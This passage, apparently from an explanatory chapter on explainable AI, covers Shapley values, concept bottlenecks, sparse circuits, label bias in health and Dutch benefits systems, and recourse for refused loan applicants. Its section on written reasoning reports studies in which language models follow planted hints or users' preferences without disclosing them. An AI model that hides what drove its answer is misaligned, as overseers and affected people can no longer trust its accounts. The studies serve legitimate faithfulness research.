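If income goes in first, it adds 2 points (from 5 to 7) and the missed payment then takes away 1 (from 7 to 6). If the missed payment goes in first, it takes away 3 (from 5 to 2) and income then adds 4 (from 2 to 6). The averages are +3 for income and −2 for the missed payment.

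Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores, here 3 − 2 = 1, and a feature that never affects the output gets zero. However, the applicant will probably take the −2 to mean that without the missed payment they would have scored 8 and got the loan. The table shows that they would have scored 7 and still been refused. The −2 is an average that includes the effect of a missed payment on people with a lower income, which is no use to this applicant.

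The explanation also depends on who the applicant is compared with, even when the lender's original formula is used. Compared with someone who earns 2,000 euros, has been in their job for 4 years and has 1 missed payment, the applicant gets +2 for income, −2 for years in the job and 0 for the missed payment. Compared with someone who earns 3,000 euros, has been in their job for 4 years and has no missed payments, the applicant gets 0, −2 and −2. Both calculations are correct, but the missed payment counts as a reason for the refusal only in the second.

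The number of combinations to evaluate grows from four with two features to more than eight million with 23, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. Many of the combinations also match no real person. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such methods often replace an input with a value, such as zero, that was never used in that role during training. The measured effect then partly reflects how the model behaves on nonsensical inputs.

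A counterfactual explanation is a statement of a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. A program searches for the input closest to the applicant's that gets a different outcome. With the lender's original formula, the applicant is 2 points short, so any of these changes would be enough:

- a monthly income of 4,000 euros instead of 3,000
- 4 years in the present job instead of 2
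- no missed payments instead of 1

Anyone who can run the model can check such a statement by entering the changed figures. With the complex model in the table, the check would rule out "no missed payments", because the score would still be only 7. This is a firmer guarantee than LIME or Shapley values give, but it covers only one altered input. Somebody also has to decide how many euros count as much as a year in the job, because that determines which change is the smallest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on clinical cases, says that an explanation may be of little use to a doctor if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible modification. The statement may also stop being true if the lender replaces the model with another from the same Rashomon set.

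### Checking explanations against each other and against the model

A lender might run two or three explanation methods and hope that they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tested how often such methods agree. It based its measures of disagreement on interviews with data scientists, then applied six explanation methods to eight predictive models on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed.

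Some disagreement is expected because the methods answer different questions. In the two-feature example, LIME would give the missed payment a weight of about −1 if it considered only people with the applicant's income, and about −2 if it counted average earners equally. Neither number is wrong, but a lender could choose whichever looks better in a letter, and the applicant would have no way to tell. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) warns that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust when methods conflict, and proposes training the model so that the methods agree more. This would make the letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

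A more informative test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to language models, neural networks trained to produce text. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in the models' responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names had evidently misled the model.

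The researchers used thousands of such edits to evaluate three tools that read a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it works. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone, and two other predictor models gave the same result. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but a check of one tool found an explicit statement that the cause produced the behaviour in only 0.6% of the relevant cases. Similar tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden habit into a model, so these tools may be better at finding something planted than at explaining ordinary mistakes.

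### Building readable steps into a neural network

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts. The lender's network might turn a year of transactions into scores for "regular income", "high fixed costs" and "growing savings", and a scorecard could combine the three. A loan officer who knows that the income was irregular because of parental leave could correct that score and recompute the result. People could read how the scorecard combined the scores, but not how the network derived them from the transactions.

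The design can lose accuracy, because the answer cannot use information that no concept captures. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off. Training can also defeat the restriction in a way that is hard to see. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit can predict its concept well and still carry other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a model with this fault can be accurate while its explanations are unfaithful. For the lender this would be worse than having no labels, because an inspector who saw "regular income" would have no reason to suspect that the unit carried anything else.

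Until recently, researchers had tried concept bottlenecks only on fairly small models. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. When the model chooses a token, the score of each candidate is an exact sum:

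Token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts by itself and has about three times as many of them as named ones. After the main stages of training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions. A person cannot necessarily understand an unnamed concept, so the share that people can understand may be lower. The team could have forced the remaining 12.4% to zero but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

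Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, two conventional models from 2024. It beat the older LLaMA2 7B, which averaged 48.2%. All three conventional models were trained with more computing power, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. In a fairer test, the team compared smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the loss did not grow with scale. After instruction training, however, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and LLaMA3 8B 55.4%, so anyone who needs a capable assistant would still give up a lot of performance by choosing Steerling-8B.

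In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole calculation traceable. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and it normally uses almost all of its weights. The team trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit then had few enough connections for a person to follow.

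The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the network produces the matching mark.

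To check this account, the researchers froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and the network could still do the task. When they froze the circuit instead, performance collapsed. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had seen is much stronger evidence for an explanation than its plausibility alone.

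Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. A researcher needed about a day to work out each circuit, and the team had picked three that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary networks. This could make the work easier to automate, but the models would still need as much computing power to run. Closing a quotation is also a much simpler task than judging a year of bank transactions.

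### Taking a language model at its word

The lender might instead give the application to a language model and ask for its reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text takes little effort to obtain and is in plain language, and it can influence the answer because the model uses it as input. But ordinary training does not ensure that the text includes everything that influenced the answer.

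*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in a model's explanations. An explanation is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites one that did not. Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives a missed payment as its reason. The explanation is incomplete if the applicant's street name also affected the decision, and unsound if the missed payment did not affect it.

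Researchers usually test for incompleteness by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, a second language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role. This happened in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and a model's size said little about where it would fall. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

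| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same responses another way gave 82.6% overall. Earlier researchers had found 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. It would be unwise to quote any of these figures as the faithfulness of language models in general. But in all these studies, the reasoning left out a decisive factor often enough to matter in a lending decision.

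An applicant would normally see the final answer, which is less complete than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A lender that wrote its letters from the final answers would leave out information contained in the reasoning.

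The hints in these tests are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to office work. The researchers asked 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, about debatable matters and gave them a clue to the user's preference, such as a political leaning. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool returned. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the decision to do so appeared in the model's reasoning.

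In their reasoning, all 15 models disclosed the influence of a plain summary in the user's message most, and that of raw material from a tool least. Instructing the models to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from the user's message rose. The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised its AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the clue came from a tool. A lending assistant would get most of its information about applicants from files, where the reasoning helped least.

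*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to look for arguments for one answer, and those arguments might then determine what it concludes. The explanation would be incomplete but not unsound. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but if an applicant's street name had started the search for arguments, the explanation would still leave that out.

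It also matters whether the written steps affect the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to test whether the rest follows them, and finds that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step changes the chance of the final answer. A small model gave the answer that a cue suggested 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. With the cue present, the answer was almost decided before the reasoning began, and most of the steps made no real difference, though the text still looked like reasoning.

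*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves do help people predict their behaviour. It also reports a serious failure, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than 50,000 dollars and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race and marital status but not the occupation, the prediction reversed. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, although the example does not show which one mattered because both were changed at once. Training can reduce such omissions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives examples of models that, after training, openly say they are deferring to the user's opinion. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own answer, and the improvement carried over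 to kinds of prompt not in the training data.

### Part of the computation, or a report about it

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an explanation that a designer has built into a model:

- **Nativeness:** the quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation correctly predicts what happens to the output when someone changes those quantities.
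- **Validity:** the changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
- **Interpretation:** the descriptions that people read are accurate.
- **Coverage:** the quantities account for a stated share of the output, and the model's makers report what is left over.

An explanation is native if it is part of the computation rather than a report about it. The "−2" in the lender's original letter is the number the program subtracted, so removing the missed payment must raise the score by exactly 2. The "−2" in the Shapley example is a summary that another program calculated afterwards, and removing the missed payment raised the score by 1. Written reasoning is in between, because the model uses the text but can also reach the answer without it.

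A report can still be accurate. A counterfactual explanation is a report, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. A native quantity can have a misleading name, like the "sports" unit that also encodes gender. An inspector can establish from the design that a quantity is native, and what arithmetic follows from that, but has to run experiments to find out whether its label is right. Checking whether a report agrees with the model also takes experiments. Before putting Shapley values in its letters, the lender could take a thousand refused applications, change each feature that the letter gives as a reason, and count how often the decision comes out as the letter would lead an applicant to expect. It would have to repeat this every time it retrained the model.

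## Sorting people and outcomes into categories

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose the applicant learns from the lender's letter that one missed payment lowered their score by 2 points. The arithmetic is right, but the "missed payment" is a phone bill they refused to pay because they had already cancelled the contract. Somebody at the lender or the credit bureau had decided that a disputed bill counts as a missed payment. If it did not count, the applicant would score 8 and get the loan. Neither a simpler model nor a better explanation method would have changed that decision.

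### Three places where someone draws a line

Developers categorise data when they choose the label, choose and define the features, and decide which classes the output can take.

The lender's program learns from past loans labelled "repaid" or "not repaid". A borrower who repaid in full but four months late must be given one label or the other. If the lender counts late payers as "not repaid", the program will give low scores to people who resemble them, such as people with irregular incomes. A lender that makes money on late fees could instead use "profitable" as the label, and the program might favour applicants who struggle to pay on time. The program learns to predict whichever label it is given, so a low error rate doesn't show that the lender chose the right one.

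Features raise the same problem. A freelance translator has worked for eight years, earns 3,000 euros in an average month and has no missed payments. If "present job" means the current contract, which began in the spring, the translator has 0 years and scores 6. If it means the occupation, the translator has 8 years and scores 14. By choosing the first definition, the lender rewards people for staying with one employer but not for staying in one trade. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of what data to collect, and how, as a choice about values.

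The lender's output has two classes, "approve" and "refuse". With a third class, "refer to a loan officer", for scores of 6 and 7, the original applicant would talk to an officer instead of being rejected. The New Zealand insurer mentioned earlier went further by giving its software no class for rejection. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) argue more generally in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that the order of values designed into a system determines which actions it can take.

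An inspector can read all these definitions before the lender trains a model, if somebody wrote them down. Standard forms exist for documenting datasets in this way. Yurrita and colleagues observe that these forms often have a section for ethical considerations but no guidance on how to recognise an ethical consideration. For example, the entry "years in present job: time since start of current contract" restarts the count with each new contract, but most readers who have never worked freelance would see nothing unusual in it.

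### Whether a category measures what its name says

The lender uses time in a job as a stand-in for steady income, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call something that can't be observed directly a construct, and they have long dealt with the problems that arise when researchers measure something observable in its place. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' methods to computer science. They argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in. Construct validity, which is always a matter of degree, is how well a recorded category measures what its users say it measures.

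Jacobs and Wallach give an example from Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within one period, and the system then recorded a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. Human Rights Watch reported the error after it had affected claimants. Jacobs and Wallach note that the developers could have anticipated it by checking whether the income figure stayed the same when the period began on a different day. They call this test-retest reliability, which means that repeated measurements should agree if the thing being measured has not changed. The same check would help the translator, whose income adds 2 points to the score in a month with 1,000 euros of fees and 10 points in a month with 5,000 euros.

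A measure can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the lender could apply to "years in present job" as a measure of steady income:

| Aspect | Question for the lender | What it needs for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible? | A sample of records |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything that makes an income steady, and nothing else? | The definition, and knowledge of how people work |
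| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a trusted measure, such as how much bank deposits vary? | Data on both |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something else too closely, such as age? | Data on both |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure, such as paying rent on time? | Outside data |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know, for example that seasonal workers have less steady incomes than civil servants? | Data on known groups |
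| Consequential validity | What happens to people when the lender uses it? | Observation in use |

The lender can therefore do much of the checking in advance, though some of it requires data that lenders do not normally collect. It can also predict the consequences, but it cannot confirm them before it starts lending.

The table omits ordinary accuracy tests, which usually measure how well a model predicts its label on records the developers held back. A model can do this very well with a bad label. COMPAS, the American risk score, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with another arrest-based score would give false reassurance, because both would share this fault. The rule list that matched COMPAS in Broward County learned to predict new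 criminal charges, so it had a similar limitation, and neither result measures how well anyone can predict crime.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted which patients would cost the most the following year. It used insurance records of diagnoses, medicines, procedures and past costs, but not race.

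At the hospital they studied, the program automatically selected patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

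The program's cost predictions were about right for both Black and White patients, so checking it against its own label would have revealed little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers mention several likely reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, low trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. When people with equal needs receive unequal care, even accurate cost predictions give a biased estimate of need.

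To measure how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
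| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differed only moderately in how much cost or illness they captured, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled. The researchers also simulated enrolling as many people as the hospital had. When they chose the people with the highest predicted costs, 17.2% were Black, and choosing those with the worst predicted health raised this to 29.2%. The study's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which the researchers got by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. None of the label changes they tried had as large an effect.

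Review by doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given. Loan officers may likewise fail to catch the faults of a lender's categories, although doctors who knew about this fault might have done better.

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programme existed partly to save money, the whole industry did the same, and insurers already had the figures. An inspector who read the specification could have asked whether cost was a good measure of need, and someone who knew the history of American health care might have guessed that it was not. But measuring the gap required linked medical records, and an inspector who checked only whether race was among the features would have found nothing.

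### Two classes of nationality

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. The scandal had many causes, and one of the smaller ones was a feature with two classes. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the feature worked.

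From 2013 the benefits office used a model to choose which applications staff checked by hand. A program trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre. The model gave every application a risk score from 0 to 1, and each month staff checked the 100 with the highest scores. From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being non-Dutch could not produce a high score by itself, but together with other indicators it could lead to a check. The office could then hold back the family's payment while it asked for documents.

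Nationality is relevant to entitlement, because an applicant must either be Dutch or live in the country lawfully. But the class "not Dutch" grouped a German registered in Utrecht and a Canadian with a valid residence permit with people who had no right to be in the country. The regulator's penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), sets out a more accurate indicator: Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality, or another nationality with a valid permit. Because this alternative was available, the regulator found the cruder indicator unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because nothing objectively justified the distinction. The minister of finance accepted the findings and said this should never have happened. The fines came to 2.75 million euros and also covered two other uses of nationality, including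 keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which had no bearing on entitlement.

In the terms of Jacobs and Wallach, the indicator lacked content validity. Anyone who compared its definition with the law could have seen this, but few people were able to make that comparison. In July 2017 the tax administration told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applications for extra checks, and the director of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established the facts from scorecards that it had demanded. It could not confirm the administration's statement that the indicator dated from 2013, because nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016. Although the model had one of the most readable forms there is, staff who checked applications could not see which indicators had produced a score.

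The office eventually dropped the indicator, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The tax administration attributed this to better public information and an improved application form. The office would presumably have kept the indicator for longer if it had still predicted errors. The findings show that nationality contributed to the decision to check some families, but not how many.

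### Labels from a photograph, and labels from a language model

Researchers have used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, to train and test image classifiers since 2009. Some of its categories for people were insults, and critics drew wide attention to them in 2019. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) examined the 2,832 categories for people and concluded that at most 158 should remain.

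The review checked whether each category was safe to use and whether it was imageable, meaning that people could recognise it in a picture. "Bridegroom" and "scuba diver" passed easily. "Debtor" would be less offensive than many labels, but a photograph can't show whether somebody owes money. A classifier trained on such a label would still learn to apply it, from clothes, surroundings or whatever else had guided the people who labelled the pictures. This is again a failure of content validity, and an inspector could have found it by reading a public list. It may have lasted so long partly because most researchers used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which came from this part of the collection.

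Removing labels was easier than balancing the photographs that remained. *Towards Fairer Datasets* also analysed those photographs by gender, skin colour and age, and recommended ways of balancing them. This requires somebody to judge these traits in strangers from their pictures, which creates new categories with their own faults. Jacobs and Wallach think that people should report these traits themselves where possible, and that inferring them is likely to do harm even when researchers take care.

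Developers now often use a language model to assign the labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Repeating the same question ten times will expose random errors, but a judge that consistently misapplies the category will give the same wrong answer each time. The definition of a category can also change a result considerably, as it did in Young's experiment on written reasoning.

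*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that people who evaluate AI systems still pay little attention to construct validity, and examines how errors build up across a series of automated steps. A lender might use one model to tag bank transactions, another to decide whether the income is "regular", and a third to check the result. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 73% of cases. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption about how freelancers earn money, their errors are not independent, and the third model will approve the other two's mistakes.

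### Reasons people recognise and descriptions they can refuse

The lender's letter lists every feature, figure and number of points, as required, including "years in present job: 0". The translator has worked without a break for eight years and will probably conclude that the lender mixed up the files. The lender could easily make the letter clearer by printing the definition, "time since the start of your current contract". The translator would still have no loan but would know what to object to. A category therefore contributes to explicability only if the people it describes understand it as the developers meant it.

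Leftover classes are the hardest to explain. In *Residual Categories*, the sociologist Star (2010) gives examples such as "none of the above", "not elsewhere specified" and "incoherent". A reply might count as incoherent because the person has dementia, speaks another language or is tired of surveys. If the lender deducted a point for the occupation "other", its letter could give that as the reason, but nobody could say what the deduction was for, because the people in this class may have nothing in common except that the form had no box for their occupation.

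Categories also affect autonomy, because people are less free to act on their own choices when others decide how they may describe themselves. Jacobs and Wallach mention websites that require users to select "male" or "female" to open an account. A designer can remove that restriction in minutes, and an inspector can confirm the change by looking at the form. Some facts that people report about themselves should still be checked. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. A lender has good reason to verify income, but much less reason to insist on its own account of someone's gender.

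The applicant with the phone bill might ask the lender to delete the entry because they never owed the money, which is a matter for an appeal. Or they could argue that disputed bills should not count as missed payments for anybody until someone has settled the dispute. Deleting the entry helps one person but doesn't change the category, so the lender needs a separate way for people to object to definitions, and a member of staff with the authority to change them.

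Refusing to be categorised is harder, because the program has to treat a blank answer in some way. On the Dutch benefits office's scorecard of May 2018, applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown received the same points as applicants in one of the two classes. An applicant who leaves a box empty may not realise that the program has filled it in. The lender can at least state how it treats blanks, and an inspector can check this by submitting an application with the box empty.

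Letting everyone decline to be categorised also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap in care only because the hospital held patients' own reports of their race. They counted everyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever other identities they reported, and so could not study people with several identities separately. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe a similar conflict over the US government's 1997 decision to let people choose more than one race in official statistics. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington for the option, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that policy depended on. Both sides had a point. A lender can ease the conflict by making questions about identity optional, keeping the answers out of the model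 and giving only its auditors access, but the auditors will be able to detect less as more people decline.

### Which features a person can change

A refused applicant also wants to know what they could do differently, and this depends on what kinds of facts the lender records. Researchers commonly sort features into three kinds:

- **Immutable:** nothing will change it, such as a date of birth.
- **Changeable, but not by choice:** it can change, but the person cannot bring the change about. Years in the present job increase by one each year, whatever the applicant does.
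- **Actionable:** the person can deliberately change it, for example by closing an unused credit card.

The lender's formula does badly by this standard. A missed payment stays on the record until the credit bureau deletes it, and an applicant can't quickly build up two years in a job. The third feature is income, which a nurse on a fixed pay scale can do little to change. An applicant could therefore understand the formula fully and still have no practical way to improve their score soon. The lender could have seen this as soon as it chose the three features, and looked for others that predict repayment and that applicants can improve through effort, such as regular saving.

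Deciding which features count as actionable involves judgement. Whether income is actionable depends on the person and on whether they have a month or five years to change it. There are also features that people can change but can't reasonably be asked to. They can move to another district or stop taking parental leave, for example, but most of us would think it wrong for a lender to suggest either.

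The developer who writes a program to compute recourse usually has to do the sorting first. But developers do not know each applicant's circumstances, and their employer may prefer a list that makes refusals look easy to remedy. Dobbe and colleagues want people affected by a system to have ways to dissent during design, testing and use, and Yurrita and colleagues object to assessments that rely on technical experts alone. A sensible division for the loan system would be for the lender, with outside review, to fix a list of changes it will never suggest to anyone, and for each applicant to mark which of the remaining features they can change. Applicants will sometimes be wrong about this too, so they should be able to revise their answers.

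### Better categories, or quicker ways to notice bad ones

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that bias from labels can be fixed, though it takes knowledge of the field and repeated attempts. They showed their results to the program's manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own data for 3.7 million patients, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's label, replacing it with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

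Bowker and Star hold that every category inescapably favours some point of view and silences another, so designers can only choose whom a scheme will serve badly. Star gives the example of the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which has 77 classes for jobs "not elsewhere classified". A job goes into one of these classes if too few people do it, and by that rule "prime minister" would too. Adding a class for every rare job would leave most classes too small for statistics, and Star sees no simple solution. The lender has the same difficulty, because a high penalty on complexity prevents it from treating its eight seasonal workers separately.

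The repaired label supports both views. It removed most of a serious bias, which is strong evidence that some schemes are better than others, and Bowker and Star do not claim otherwise. But the repair came only after the program had been in use across the country, and the new label may still make people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a medical record lists only the conditions that a doctor has diagnosed.

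Designers can prevent the faults they think to test for. The Universal Credit team could have tested the case of a claimant whose payday moved, and the lender could test its form with a freelancer, a person paid every four weeks and a disputed bill before opening for business. Asking people in unusual situations to try the form would add more cases, but no set of tests will cover everything. Valid categories can also become less valid because people change their behaviour in response to them. Jacobs and Wallach report that when American school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers began to teach to the test, which made the scores a poorer measure of teaching. Similarly, borrowers who learn that years in a job count may stay in jobs they would otherwise leave.

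For these reasons, Bowker and Star seem right that a design which neglects use will become oppressive or irrelevant, even if most categories can be improved. The lender could count how many applicants choose "other", how often they ask for corrections, and which feature loan officers override most often. A sudden rise in any of these numbers would be a reason to review a definition. The lender could also add a box where applicants describe their situation in their own words. None of these measures would detect freelancers who find no box that fits and never apply.

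## Showing people what they could change

The lender's letter tells the applicant that they scored 6 and needed 8. A more useful letter would also tell them how to reach 8. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, assuming the present decision is correct. A counterfactual explanation gives different figures that the lender would have approved, but it provides recourse only if this applicant can reach those figures.

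### Finding the cheapest change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into a search problem. A program looks for the action a that makes this number as small as possible:

cost(a; x), where f(x + a) = approve and a belongs to A(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's recorded figures, a for a list of changes to them, and f for the lender's decision rule. A(x) is the set of changes that somebody with those figures could make. The cost is a number that represents how hard the changes are.

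The applicant cannot remove the missed payment, so the program may change only income and years in the job. Any of these would add the 2 points they need:

- 1,000 euros more a month
- two more years in the present job
- 500 euros more a month and one more year

Whoever defines A(x) has to decide whether waiting for the extra years counts as an action. They also have to exclude impossible changes, such as losing a doctorate or having half a credit card.

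The cost function is harder to settle, because it has to compare euros with years. Ustun and colleagues compare them by percentiles, which show where a figure ranks among all applicants. Suppose the lender's applicants are distributed like this:

| Change | Income percentile | Job percentile | Largest shift | Sum of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros more | 50 → 75 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Two more years | 50 | 40 → 60 | 20 | 20 |
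| 500 euros and one year | 50 → 63 | 40 → 51 | 13 | 24 |

If the program measures difficulty by the largest shift in any one feature, it recommends the combination. If it adds up the shifts, it recommends waiting two years. Ustun and colleagues propose the largest shift for auditing a model, because a minimum difficulty of 25 then means that every route to approval moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. For letters they propose a logarithmic sum, in which a step counts as harder the higher a person already stands. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as about 6.6 times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. By default, both versions treat a percentile of income as equally hard to gain as a percentile of time in a job. An expert can adjust this, but an applicant whose contract ends in the spring may be unable to wait two years, even if the program rates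 waiting as the easier option.

Offering several options reduces the damage from a bad cost function. After finding the lowest-cost action, the program can rule out changing that same combination of features and search again, repeating this until it has a list. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding the list to the notice of reasons that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

A short list can still mislead, because it leaves out the features that have to stay the same. If the applicant earns 1,000 euros more but misses another payment, the score is 8 + 2 − 4 = 6 again. The letter should therefore include what must not get worse, or recommend slightly more than the minimum change.

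### When no allowed change is enough

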